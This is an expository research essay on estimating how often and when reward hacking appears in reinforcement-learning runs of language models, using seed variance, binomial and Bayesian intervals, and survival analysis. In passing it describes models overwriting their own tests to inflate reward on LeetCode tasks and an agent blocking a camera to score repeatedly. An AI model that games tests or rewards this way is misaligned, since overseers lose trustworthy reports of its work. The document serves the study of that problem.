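In asynchronous training, where rollouts and updates run at the same time, a slow rollout may miss one batch and enter the next, and the seed does not affect these delays. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes a related effect in which requests enter and leave the system at varying times. This changes how many requests the processor handles together, which in turn changes the arithmetic. It is still unclear how much timing adds to the spread between complete training runs.

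### How a rounding difference becomes a different run

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has a gap of 1/128, or about 0.0078, between neighboring numbers just above 1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

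A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and then combines them. According to LMSYS, the largest source of variation is the batch size, the number of requests that the processor handles together, because it changes how the processor splits the sums. In 50 trials that varied the batch size, Qwen3-8B gave three or four different answers to the same prompt, depending on the software for one part of the model, but only one answer when the arithmetic didn't depend on the batch size. Another common explanation is that the parts finish in a random order, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

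This could change a training run. Suppose two LeetCode runs have the same seed, and in both the model has just written a wrong program. It can stop there or continue with its own run_tests(). The software draws a random number, which is 0.000900 in both runs, and continues if that number is below the probability of continuing.

1. Rounding makes the probability 0.000901 in the first run and 0.000899 in the second. The first model starts a test function and the second stops.
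2. The first answer now overwrites the tests and earns 3.5. The second earns 0.5.
3. If the other 15 answers in the group also earn 0.5, the hack has an advantage of 3.9. In the second run, all 16 rewards are equal and the group gives no push.
4. The first run's update makes test functions slightly more likely, including on other problems. The second run's update doesn't.
5. At the next step, both runs draw the same random numbers for the same problems, but their probabilities now differ by more than rounding. More answers differ, and so do the updates that follow.

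A rounding difference will rarely decide directly whether a run discovers a reward hack. Usually it replaces one harmless word with another and the reward stays the same. But two runs with the same seed then reinforce different texts, so their weights differ after the update. Suppose rounding changes one token (a word or part of a word) in 10,000. A step with 256 answers of 500 tokens each has 128,000 tokens, so rounding would change about 13 directly, and each change can alter the rest of its answer. The two runs would then almost certainly diverge during the first step. Most of their first batch would still be the same, but later batches would have less and less in common.

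Mixture-of-experts models can amplify rounding differences. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. If two subnetworks have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the router picks, and the token then goes through different weights.

### Early measurements on games and robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) reports ten training runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, that differed only in their random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five and averaged, the two learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave p = 0.0016, as if the groups had used different methods. The exact p-value means little, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some produce much larger differences than others. Still, the average of five runs can differ greatly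 from the average of another five, even when only the seed changes.

The seed in that experiment combined several sources of randomness. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) separated them in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and gave each source its own random number generator. Five runs with every source fixed produced identical results. They then varied one source at a time, with five runs for each.

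| What varied | Average final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Exploratory moves | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Choice of past experience for each update | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |

Rounding differences in hardware arithmetic alone produced a spread of 12%, even though the agents had the same experiences for tens of thousands of steps before those differences changed enough of their actions to matter. Nagarajan and colleagues call this growth of small differences a cascading effect, and in a language model one changed token is enough to start it.

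The order of the sources in this table is uncertain. With five normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. For the final scores, the researchers found a significant difference between initial weights and hardware arithmetic only at the lenient 10% level. The choice of past experience has the smallest spread at the end of training, but the largest standard deviation when we compare each run's best score, because one network briefly scored over 200. The environment's standard deviation ranks second as a share of the average score, but in points it is lower than that of hardware arithmetic. The agents in the environment test also played a harder version of the game, where random repeats of earlier actions kept the scores low.

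The percentages also can't be treated as shares of a whole. The experiment varied each source while holding the others at one fixed value, so it doesn't show what happens when two vary together. Even with every source fixed, training produced a different learning curve on a second machine with a different processor and different software versions.

Training runs can also appear to differ because each trained agent was tested too little. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten agents for each combination of three algorithms and five Atari games, and recorded 100 games per agent. In one set, all ten agents had similar score distributions, so testing each on only a few games could have made them look different. In Q\*bert, individual agents trained with one algorithm had scores in two separate clusters, and the average score of 2,425 was among the rarest results.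 In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared when the researchers combined all the agents' scores.

### What language-model experiments add

Yuan and colleagues measured how differences in arithmetic affect trained language models, using 12 setups that combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely token, so sampling added no randomness. In BF16, a 16-bit format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a math exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setup. Under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers diverged. Two runs on the same hardware would probably differ less, because these setups also varied the type and number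 of processors.

Reinforcement learning adds another complication because the program that writes the rollouts is usually not the one that computes the updates. Both use the same weights, but they round differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) writes the resulting update for a simple algorithm as

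θ ← θ + μ · E[R(a) · ∇ log π_learner(a)], with a sampled from π_rollout.

Here θ is the model's parameters, μ is the learning rate, R(a) is the reward for answer a, and E is the average over sampled answers. The two policies should be the same, and the paper warns that the mismatch between them can destabilize training. This mismatch is different from randomness between runs, since two runs could have exactly the same mismatch at every step and remain identical. But if it makes training unstable, small random differences between runs may grow faster.

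These differences can be removed, though setting a seed isn't enough. LMSYS obtained identical curves from two GRPO runs of Qwen3-8B. This required arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size, seeded sampling, deterministic training operations and a fixed method of combining numbers across processors. Generating text took about 34% longer on average with two of the three attention programs they tested. At the time, this worked only for dense models, which don't have separate experts.

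Changing the seed can make even the first update very different. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on math problems. With one seed, 184 of the 256 rollouts in the first batch belonged to groups with mixed rewards and so contributed to the update. With another seed, only 112 did. After 200 steps, the two models solved 47.0% and 50.3% of the test problems, a modest difference given how much their first updates differed.

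Two other experiments also found little change in average accuracy between seeds. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% across six math benchmarks, and the three runs in *WinDOM* stayed within one percentage point of each other on every test. The seed mattered much more in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times using LoRA. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change it tested to the data or recipe, and the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Yet all three versions reasoned in Greek, as intended, at similar length. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the adapter's starting values from the seed's other effects, and it didn't study reward hacking. But it shows that changing the seed can alter one behavior a great deal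 without altering another, so agreement between runs on one measure is weak evidence that they agree on others.

### Dividing the variation between sources

To find out whether task order or sampling matters more, an experimenter can train with every combination of several task orders and several sampling seeds. Repeating each combination with identical settings shows how much the results vary for other reasons, such as hardware arithmetic and timing. Here is an invented example with three orders, three seeds and two repeats, where each number is the onset step of one run.

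| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | 68, 76 | 96, 88 | 78, 86 | 82 |
| Order B | 124, 116 | 106, 114 | 104, 96 | 110 |
| Order C | 92, 100 | 90, 82 | 110, 102 | 96 |
| Average | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The total variation is the sum of every run's squared distance from the overall average of 96, which comes to 3,840. It has three parts:

- **Repeats:** each run is 4 steps from the average of its cell, which gives 18 × 4² = 288, or 8% of the total.
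- **Seeds within an order:** in each row, two of the three cell averages are 10 steps from the row average. That affects 12 runs and gives 12 × 10² = 1,200, or 31%.
- **Orders:** the averages for orders A and B are 14 steps from 96. They also cover 12 runs, so this part is 12 × 14² = 2,352, or 61%.

The share attributed to order is slightly too high because the row averages still include some random variation from the seeds and repeats. Subtracting this variation lowers the share to 58%. A larger problem is that the estimate is based on only three orders. If onset times are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation between orders could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value.

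All three seeds have the same average onset, so none of them is early or late in general. Seed 1 gives the earliest onset under order A and the latest under order B. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one source depends on the other. An interaction is quite likely here because changing the task order applies the same random numbers to different problems, so there is no particular reason to expect a sample that is lucky under order A to be lucky under order B.

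Varying one source at a time is misleading when sources interact. An experimenter who tried the three task orders only with seed 1 would get average onsets of 72, 120 and 96, with a variance of 576. With seed 2, the averages would be 92, 110 and 86, with a variance of 156. Task order would look almost four times as important with seed 1 as with seed 2.

The percentages also change if the outcome is simply whether a run reached onset before a deadline. The same 18 runs give these results, with each run scored as 1 if it reached onset in time and 0 if it didn't:

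| Outcome | Runs that reached onset | Share of variation between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Exact onset step | 18 of 18 | 61% |
| Onset by step 80 | 3 of 18 | 40% |
| Onset by step 100 | 11 of 18 | 49% |
| Onset by step 120 | 17 of 18 | 12% |

The runs are the same, but by step 120 all but one have reached onset, so the number that have done so hardly differs between task orders. With a deadline of step 100, a yes-or-no outcome also treats onsets at steps 68 and 96 as equal, but onsets at steps 100 and 102 as opposites. A statement such as "task order explains half of the variation" therefore needs to include the outcome and the deadline. Outcomes with two peaks, where some runs hack heavily and others hardly at all, behave much like a yes-or-no outcome.

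Deng and colleagues used something close to a crossed design, with ten separately seeded runs on each of two random task orders, all from the same checkpoint. They don't estimate how much of the variation comes from order and how much from seed, and because each run has its own seed, their data can't separate sampling effects from hardware effects. At about 49 A100 hours per run, the 18 runs in the invented example would take about 880 A100 hours. With fully reproducible software, both repeats in a cell would give the same result, so only one would be needed. That would halve the number of runs, though slower generation would offset some of the time saved.

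## What one run or a few runs reveal about the probability

Many published results come from one run or three. The simplest way to learn from so few runs is to record only whether each one reached onset by the deadline. That leaves one unknown, the probability q that a given run does so.

### Each run as a yes-or-no trial

If n runs are independent and each has the same probability q of hacking, the chance that exactly k of them hack is

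P(k of n | q) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k).

This is the binomial formula. Once the runs finish, k and n are fixed, and the formula shows how well each value of q fits the result. If one of three runs hacks, the formula becomes 3q(1 − q)². This result is most likely at q = 1/3, where its probability is 44%, but its probability is still 24% at q = 10% and 19% at q = 70%.

The formula applies if the experimenter keeps the recipe the same, gives every run its own random numbers, and chooses the threshold and the deadline before looking at the results. If ten runs share one task order, they are ten trials of the recipe with that order. They are weaker evidence about a recipe that reshuffles the tasks for each run, because the shared order could have made a hack more or less likely in all ten.

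The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a range for q based on k, the number of runs that hacked. Its lower end is the value of q at which the chance of k or more hacked runs is 2.5%. Its upper end is the value at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%. If no run hacks, the lower end is 0%, and if every run hacks, the upper end is 100%. Over many repetitions of an experiment, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true probability.

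| Hacked runs | 95% exact interval | 95% interval, uniform prior | Mean, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% | 16% to 99% | 67% |
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% | 1% to 84% | 33% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.8% to 91% | 7% to 81% | 40% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% | 0.6% to 60% | 20% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 40% to 99% | 80% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0.2% to 28% | 8% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 58% |

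The last two columns come from a Bayesian calculation explained below. Even ten runs leave a wide range of plausible probabilities. Agreement among three runs is weak evidence, because a recipe that produces hacking in 30% of runs gives three identical results in 37% of three-run experiments. Continuous scores can also agree by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval around the average result on two tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores and the next 17 varied more.

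Many papers use a simpler interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a normal approximation. For one hacked run in three, the interval is −20% to 87%. For none in three, it has zero width, which would rule out hacking after only three clean runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these intervals on simulated evaluations of language models and found that they missed the true value too often, even with 100 observations. They also consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, a corrected approximation, or a Bayesian one.

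For one or two runs, the exact interval is the better choice even though it is wider. If there is only one run and it hacks, the 95% Wilson interval starts at 21%. When the true probability is 20%, this happens 20% of the time, so the interval misses the true probability in 20% of experiments instead of the intended 5%. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over all possible true values, which hides such cases.

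When no run hacks, there is a shortcut. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons who report no complications in n operations that the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. This "rule of three" approximates the value of q at which n clean results have a 5% chance, and they recommend it for n above 30. With 30 clean runs it gives 10%, and the exact value is 9.5%. With three clean runs it gives 100% instead of 63%. (The table has 71% for that case because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.)

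### How much one hacked run should change a reader's mind

Before seeing any runs, a reader usually has some idea of how likely hacking is. The Bayesian method writes this down as a prior distribution over q and updates it with the results. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to q^(a − 1)(1 − q)^(b − 1). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that Beta(a, b) carries as much information as having already seen a events in a + b trials. After k hacked runs in n, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with a mean of

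(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of q as equally likely. One hacked run turns it into Beta(2, 1), whose mean of two thirds is the probability that the next run hacks. Predictions about several runs also depend on the remaining uncertainty about q. The chance that the next three runs all stay clean is 10%, but it would be 4% if q were known to be two thirds.

Two thirds is a high estimate to draw from one run, and much of it comes from the prior:

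| Prior | Mean before any run | After one hacked run | After three clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% | 20% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 5% | 52.5% | 1.25% |

The last two priors have the same mean, but a hacked run changes them by very different amounts. Beta(1, 19) has the weight of 20 earlier runs, so one more hardly matters. Beta(0.05, 0.95) has the weight of a single run and puts most of its probability near 0% and a little near 100%. It suits someone who thinks most recipes almost never hack, a few almost always do, and recipes in between are uncommon. One hacked run then suggests that this recipe may be one of the few that almost always hack. The unprotected LeetCode runs and the digit task give some support to such a prior, but the easier LeetCode problems and the middle of Metoyer's DoorKey range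 count against it.

Winkler and colleagues warn that even priors meant to express ignorance can give different answers when an event has not yet happened. With no events in ten trials, a uniform prior gives a 5% chance that the probability exceeds 23.8%. Other commonly used symmetric priors can lower that limit as close to zero as one likes. Winkler and colleagues recommend choosing a prior that reflects what is known. With only a few training runs, it is probably most honest to show the answer under two or three priors.

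How strongly a run favors one value of q over another doesn't depend on the prior. A hacked run has probability q, so it is ten times as likely if q is 50% as if q is 5%. Someone who had thought 5% ten times as plausible as 50% should find them equally plausible after one hacked run. That run barely helps distinguish 50% from 90%, because it is only 1.8 times as likely if q is 90%. A clean run favors 5% over 50% by only 1.9 to one, so it takes four clean runs to shift the odds more than tenfold.

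A confirmed hacked run also proves that the recipe can produce the behavior, but clean runs can't rule it out, however many there are. One run may be enough to show that a kind of reward hacking is possible. Estimating how often it happens takes many more runs, as does having a fair chance of seeing an uncommon hack even once. If a recipe produces hacking in 10% of runs, the probability that 28 runs are all clean is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one hacked run requires 29 runs. The last column below uses Deng and colleagues' estimate of 49 A100 hours per run.

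| Per-run probability | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one hack | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 245 |
| 20% | 14 | 686 |
| 10% | 29 | 1,421 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,891 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,651 |

### Why more rollouts don't replace more runs

A single LeetCode run produces 51,200 rollouts, but they are not independent samples, because they all come from policies shaped by the same chance events early in training. In the earlier invented example of recipe B, three of ten models always hack and seven never do. If the recipe's 10,000 test attempts were independent, the standard error of the 30% average would be 0.5 percentage points. Counting each run as one observation instead gives a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or 14.5 points.

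The correlation ρ between two attempts by the same model determines how much a large number of attempts is worth. With m attempts per model and N in total, they carry as much information about the average as

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. For recipe B, ρ is 1 and the 10,000 attempts are worth ten. Even with ρ = 0.1 they would be worth only 99.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates these sources of variation for agents in small grid worlds, using 30 training seeds for each of two network architectures. It splits the variance of a score into differences between seeds, differences between maps, a part for seeds that do unusually well or badly on particular maps, and noise from repeating the same test. With n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r repeats, the variance of the average score is

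σ²(seed)/n_s + σ²(map)/n_m + σ²(seed × map)/(n_s n_m) + σ²(noise)/(n_s n_m n_r).

More repeats shrink only the last term, and more maps shrink the last three. Only more seeds shrink the first. With one seed, the experimenter can't estimate that term, because there is no second run to compare with the first run.

Checkpoints don't count as extra runs either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats a training run as the unit of replication, and its checkpoints and any further training from them as repeated measurements of that run. Suppose an experimenter continues training from step 60 of one run ten times with new seeds, and nine of the ten hack. The probability of hacking from that checkpoint is high, but a fresh run of the whole recipe could have a much lower probability, because the original run may already have been unusually close to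 takeoff at step 60.

Interrupted training can also make one run look like several. In the logs for *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains language-model agents, a run may be split into segments where training stopped and resumed. The paper counts these segments as one run, and each of its original main results comes from one run with seed 0.

### Ways to get the count wrong

The intervals above assume that every run is counted, whatever its outcome. But people often hear about a run because it hacked. Suppose a company trains ten models with the same recipe and publishes a report about one that hacked, without mentioning the others. The chance that at least one of ten runs hacks is 99.9% if q is 50% and 40% if q is 5%. The report is therefore only 2.5 times as likely if q is 50% as if q is 5%, whereas a hack in a single run reported regardless of outcome would be ten times as likely.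 If the company would have kept training models until one hacked, it would have published the report for any q above zero, so the report would show only that the behavior is possible.

Selection can also hide hacking. Henderson and colleagues found that papers on reinforcement learning sometimes report only the best few of several trials. If one of five LeetCode runs hacks and a paper reports the three that solve the most problems honestly, the hacked run would probably be left out, and the published share of hacked runs would be zero. The share would probably be one in three if the paper instead reported the three runs with the highest training reward, because hacks raise the reward.

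Choosing the seeds in advance prevents this. Before training began, *Memory or a Clock?* set three pilot seeds and a rule for generating the other 27.

Researchers also change the recipe as they go. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a prompt, one run each, and every variant has a 10% chance of hacking. The chance that at least one run hacks is 88%. The team then picks a variant that hacked and calls it prone to hacking. With a uniform prior, they would estimate its probability of hacking at two thirds, but a new run would still hack only 10% of the time. The simplest remedy is to leave out the run that led to the choice and estimate q, the probability of hacking, from new runs of the chosen recipe. Pooling all 20 runs would work here only because the variants are equally likely to hack. If their probabilities differed, the pooled share might not match any of them.

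A reader named Saxena ran the published code for the unprotected LeetCode experiment and saw almost no hacking, although all three original runs had hacked. The cause is not known. If the recipe was the same, the count becomes three of four, and the exact interval for the probability of hacking becomes 19% to 99%. But the recipe may have changed unintentionally, through differences in data, software or run length, in which case Saxena's run should not be counted with the original three.

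Another problem is stopping as soon as one run hacks. If q is 10% and an experimenter repeats the recipe until a run hacks, then reports one divided by the number of runs, the average reported share is 26%. Early hits raise the average. For example, one experiment in ten stops after a single run and reports 100%. The Bayesian calculation gives the same answer as it would for a number of runs fixed in advance, provided that the clean runs are reported too. The exact interval needs a small correction. If the first hack comes on the third run, the interval's upper end is 84% instead of 91%.

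The label on each run may also be wrong. If a detector flags a share s of hacked runs and a share f of clean ones, the probability that it flags a new run is

qs + (1 − q)f.

If a detector catches every hack (s = 1) but also flags 5% of the runs that don't hack (f = 5%), a flagged run is only 5.4 times as likely when q is 50% as when q is 5%. A flag also no longer proves that hacking is possible, because a recipe that never hacks would still be flagged in one run out of twenty.

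Winkler and colleagues describe a case where the choice of estimate mattered. A newborn, the daughter of one of the researchers, was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the false-positive rate as zero, because no false positive had occurred, implied that she certainly had the disorder. With a prior based on expert advice, the researchers estimated one false positive in 14,000 tests and a 5.3% chance that she had it. The rule-of-three upper limit of 3/13,000, though supposedly cautious, gave the lowest probability, 1.8%.

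In a coding experiment, researchers can rule out most false alarms by reading the flagged answers, since a hacked run contains hundreds of them. Missed hacks are harder to rule out because researchers may not be looking for the exploit that the model found. If a detector catches only half of hacked runs, ten clean results put the upper limit for q at 62%, compared with 31% for a detector that catches them all.

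### Too little training to hack

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a trial reports no side effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The second question matters just as much for training runs. A run that ends before reward hacking begins shows only that hacking takes longer to begin than the run lasted, and some runs end before the model has learned to do anything useful.

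Nathan Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* is a clear example. Camera Dropbox is a small grid world from *MONA* (2025), in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The game ends when a camera detects a block going into the hole. The exploit is to push a block in front of the camera first, so that the agent can score more than once. MONA is a training method meant to prevent such multi-step exploits by making the agent optimize only a short way ahead and rewarding it according to the approval of an overseer that looks further ahead.

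Heath first compares the hacking rate of ordinary training (91.5%) to that of MONA with a perfect overseer (0.0%). Both figures come from data the original researchers released, so they add no new runs to the count. Heath describes the original results as averages of ten trials, so they also don't show how many of the agents hacked.

The new experiments replace the perfect overseer with one that learns from examples, and none of them produced an agent that hacked often. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. That run lasted 1,536 training steps and none lasted more than 3,072, while the original runs lasted about a million. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything "has no opportunity to hack." He also suggests that the learned overseer may have been too poor a guide to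 teach the agent either good or bad behavior.

Suppose a run has probability c of getting far enough to hack at all, and probability q of hacking if it does. The probability of a clean result is then 1 − cq. If c = 1, a clean run favors a q of 5% over one of 50% by 1.9 to one. If c = 2%, the ratio is 1.01 to one, and even a hundred clean runs would be weaker evidence than two clean runs with c = 1.

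Heath's short runs can't be pooled into one large sample because they differ in the type of overseer, the planning horizon, the amount of overseer training data and the length of training, and most settings have only one seed. The most useful addition would be a comparison with agents given ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If those agents didn't hack either, the absence of hacking under the learned overseer would be no evidence that its approval prevents hacking.

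## Estimating when an exploit takes over

Counting hacked runs treats a clean run of 200 steps the same as a clean run of 2,000 steps, although the longer run is much better evidence that a recipe is safe. The count also depends on the deadline. Suppose an experimenter trains five runs of one recipe. Three reach onset, at steps 60, 85 and 110, and the other two are still clean when the experimenter stops them at step 200. The estimated per-run probability of hacking would be 0% with a deadline of 50 steps, 40% with a deadline of 100 and 60% with a deadline of 200.

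### One run, four onset dates

The measured onset of hacking depends on how a study defines it. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which half of the rollouts hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* uses the point at which hacks outnumber correct answers. It also counts a run as hacking if its share of correct answers falls below half the original model's, regardless of what the model does instead. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trains coding models on tests with three known loopholes and requires a hacking rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row. Lyu and colleagues require a rise of five percentage points, also at two evaluations in a row.

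Here is an invented run that starts with no hacks and gets an evaluation every ten steps:

| Step | Hacks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4% | 33% |
| 70 | 12% | 34% |
| 80 | 27% | 31% |
| 90 | 23% | 33% |
| 100 | 31% | 32% |
| 110 | 38% | 29% |
| 120 | 47% | 25% |
| 130 | 58% | 19% |

The five-point rule puts onset at step 70. The 25% rule puts it at step 100, because the hack rate falls back to 23% at step 90. The other two rules put it at step 110, when hacks start to outnumber correct answers, and at step 130, when they reach half of all rollouts. If the run had ended at step 120, it would have counted as hacked under every rule except the last.

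The step at which hacks outnumber correct answers also depends on how hard the problems are. If the share of hacks at each step were the same but only 10% of answers were correct, hacks would outnumber correct answers at step 70 instead of step 110. This can't happen later than the step at which hacks exceed half of all answers, because the two shares can't add up to more than 100%.

The choice of threshold matters most when an exploit spreads slowly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as judge and added a bonus for one chosen quirk, such as self-praise. They estimated the onset step using 12 pairs of thresholds, one for the bonus and one for how common the quirk was among high-scoring answers, and took the most frequent estimate. In an instruction-following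 task, the 12 estimates for self-praise fell between steps 478 and 492. When they instead rewarded a particular format, the quirk spread much more slowly and the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443.

Averaging runs before dating them causes a different error. Beigi and colleagues put onset near step 164, but they read that date from a curve averaged over runs. If four runs' hacking rates jump from 0% to 100% at steps 60, 100, 140 and 180, their average reaches 25% at step 60, when only the earliest run has started hacking. Half of the runs are still clean after step 100. Dating each run first and averaging the dates afterwards is safer.

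### Runs that stop before onset

Statisticians call a run censored if it ends before onset. The experimenter then knows only that onset, if it ever comes, is later than the last step. Prime Intellect's run with the hidden word "Tuesday" ended at step 100, when the word appeared in 47.7% of stories. In another of its experiments, a three-billion-parameter Llama model whose prompt allowed it to "optimize for any scoring patterns" also had not hacked by step 100. Both runs are censored at the same step, even though "Tuesday" was probably about to pass the onset threshold.

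Leaving out censored runs makes onset look too early. In the five-run example, the three hacked runs have an average onset of 85, but this ignores the two runs that reached step 200 without hacking. The error grows if training stops sooner. With a limit of 100 steps, only the onsets at 60 and 85 would remain, with an average of 72.5. Entering the clean runs as if their onset were at step 200 gives an average of 131, which is still too early. Doing this does not distort the median as long as more than half of the runs reach onset. This matters for Deng and colleagues, who enter such runs at their final step.

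The survival curve S(t) avoids this problem. It gives the probability that a run has not reached onset by step t. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it by starting at 100% and, at every onset, multiplying by the fraction of the remaining clean runs that stay clean:

| Onset at step | Clean runs just before | Fraction that stays clean | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 85 | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
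| 110 | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |

The median is the first step at which the curve falls to 50% or lower, which is step 110 here. The curve then stays at 40% until step 200, where the data end.

In this example, simple counting would give the same curve, because both clean runs outlast every onset. The method becomes useful when runs end at different times. Suppose a hardware failure ends one of the clean runs at step 70. It counts among the five runs at risk at step 60 but not among those at risk later, so the fractions become 4/5, 2/3 and 1/2, and the curve ends at 27%. Counting the failed run as clean would give 40%, and leaving it out would give 25%.

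Kaplan–Meier assumes that runs end early for reasons unrelated to hacking. If an experimenter stops runs as soon as a few hacks appear, the censored runs are the ones closest to onset, and the estimated curve will be too high.

Five runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The exact interval for the share that hacks by step 200 runs from 15% to 95%. The median onset time lies between the earliest and latest of five onset times with a probability of 1 − 2 × 0.5⁵, or 94%. In the example, that range runs from step 60 to some unknown step after 200.

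### A constant chance per step

The hazard is the probability that a run reaches onset at a given step if it has not done so before. If the hazard is the same at every step, its estimate is the number of onsets divided by the total number of steps that runs spent at risk:

3/(60 + 85 + 110 + 200 + 200) = 3/655 ≈ 0.46% per step.

With a constant hazard h, the survival curve is approximately e^(−ht), and its median is ln(2)/h, or about 151 steps. This is later than the Kaplan–Meier median of 110 because a constant hazard spreads onsets over the whole run, including the long stretch after step 110 in which none occurred. With only three onsets, the 95% interval for the median is about 52 to 734 steps.

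Now suppose that a developer wants to train for 1,000 steps. With this hazard, only 1% of runs would still be clean, so 99% would have hacked. But perhaps some runs never hack. If π is the share of runs that can, the survival curve becomes

S(t) = (1 − π) + π × S₀(t),

where S₀(t) is the survival curve of those runs alone. If all of them hack before step 200, the estimate of π is 60%, and the share of hacked runs is still 60% at step 1,000.

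Five runs are too few to determine whether the answer is 60% or 99%. It is 60% only if the onsets cluster, for instance in a normal distribution around step 85 with a standard deviation of 20. That model makes the observed results about 12 times as likely as the constant hazard does, but it has three fitted numbers instead of one, which is a lot for five runs. If the runs that can hack have a constant hazard instead, the best fit for π is practically 100%, which makes the model with safe runs practically the same as the model without them.

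Continuing the two clean runs past step 200 would help most. If the hazard is constant at 0.46% per step, the probability that both stay clean is 16% until step 400 and 5% until step 527. Running both to step 527 would roughly double the computation spent so far. Fifty new runs of 200 steps would take far more computation, but they would test whether onsets cluster, since a constant hazard predicts about six onsets between steps 140 and 200 and the clustered model predicts almost none. They would not provide direct evidence about what happens after step 200.

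The easier LeetCode runs in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* had such a continuation. Six of ten runs had hacked by step 400, and hacking rates hardly changed after that. If the hazard were constant, 60% of runs hacking by step 400 would imply 84% by step 800, and the probability that all four clean runs stayed clean until then would be only 2.6% (0.4⁴). The continuation is fairly strong evidence against a constant hazard for that recipe, though it does not prove that the remaining runs would never hack.

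Training for longer can also change the learning rate at each step. Deng and colleagues lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, from its peak near the start to almost zero at the end. At step 150, the learning rate is about 15% of its peak in a 200-step run, but still about 95% in a 1,000-step run. Because the two runs train differently even within the first 200 steps, the shorter run's survival curve may be a poor guide to that part of the longer run. Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the learning rate constant.

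### Waiting, then growth

The exploits that Lyu and colleagues tracked had each been rewarded hundreds of times before onset, which makes onset very unlikely in the first few steps. A constant hazard therefore fits poorly, though it would make sense if one lucky rollout were enough to complete the takeover.

Suppose onset requires m rewards, which arrive independently at an average rate of r per step. The time to onset then has a mean of m/r and a standard deviation of (√m)/r. If one reward is enough, the standard deviation is as large as the mean. If onset takes 300 rewards at two per step, the mean is 150 steps and the standard deviation is about nine. The hazard in that case is close to zero for the first 100 steps and then climbs steeply. Real runs should vary more, because early luck changes the rate at which later rewards arrive.

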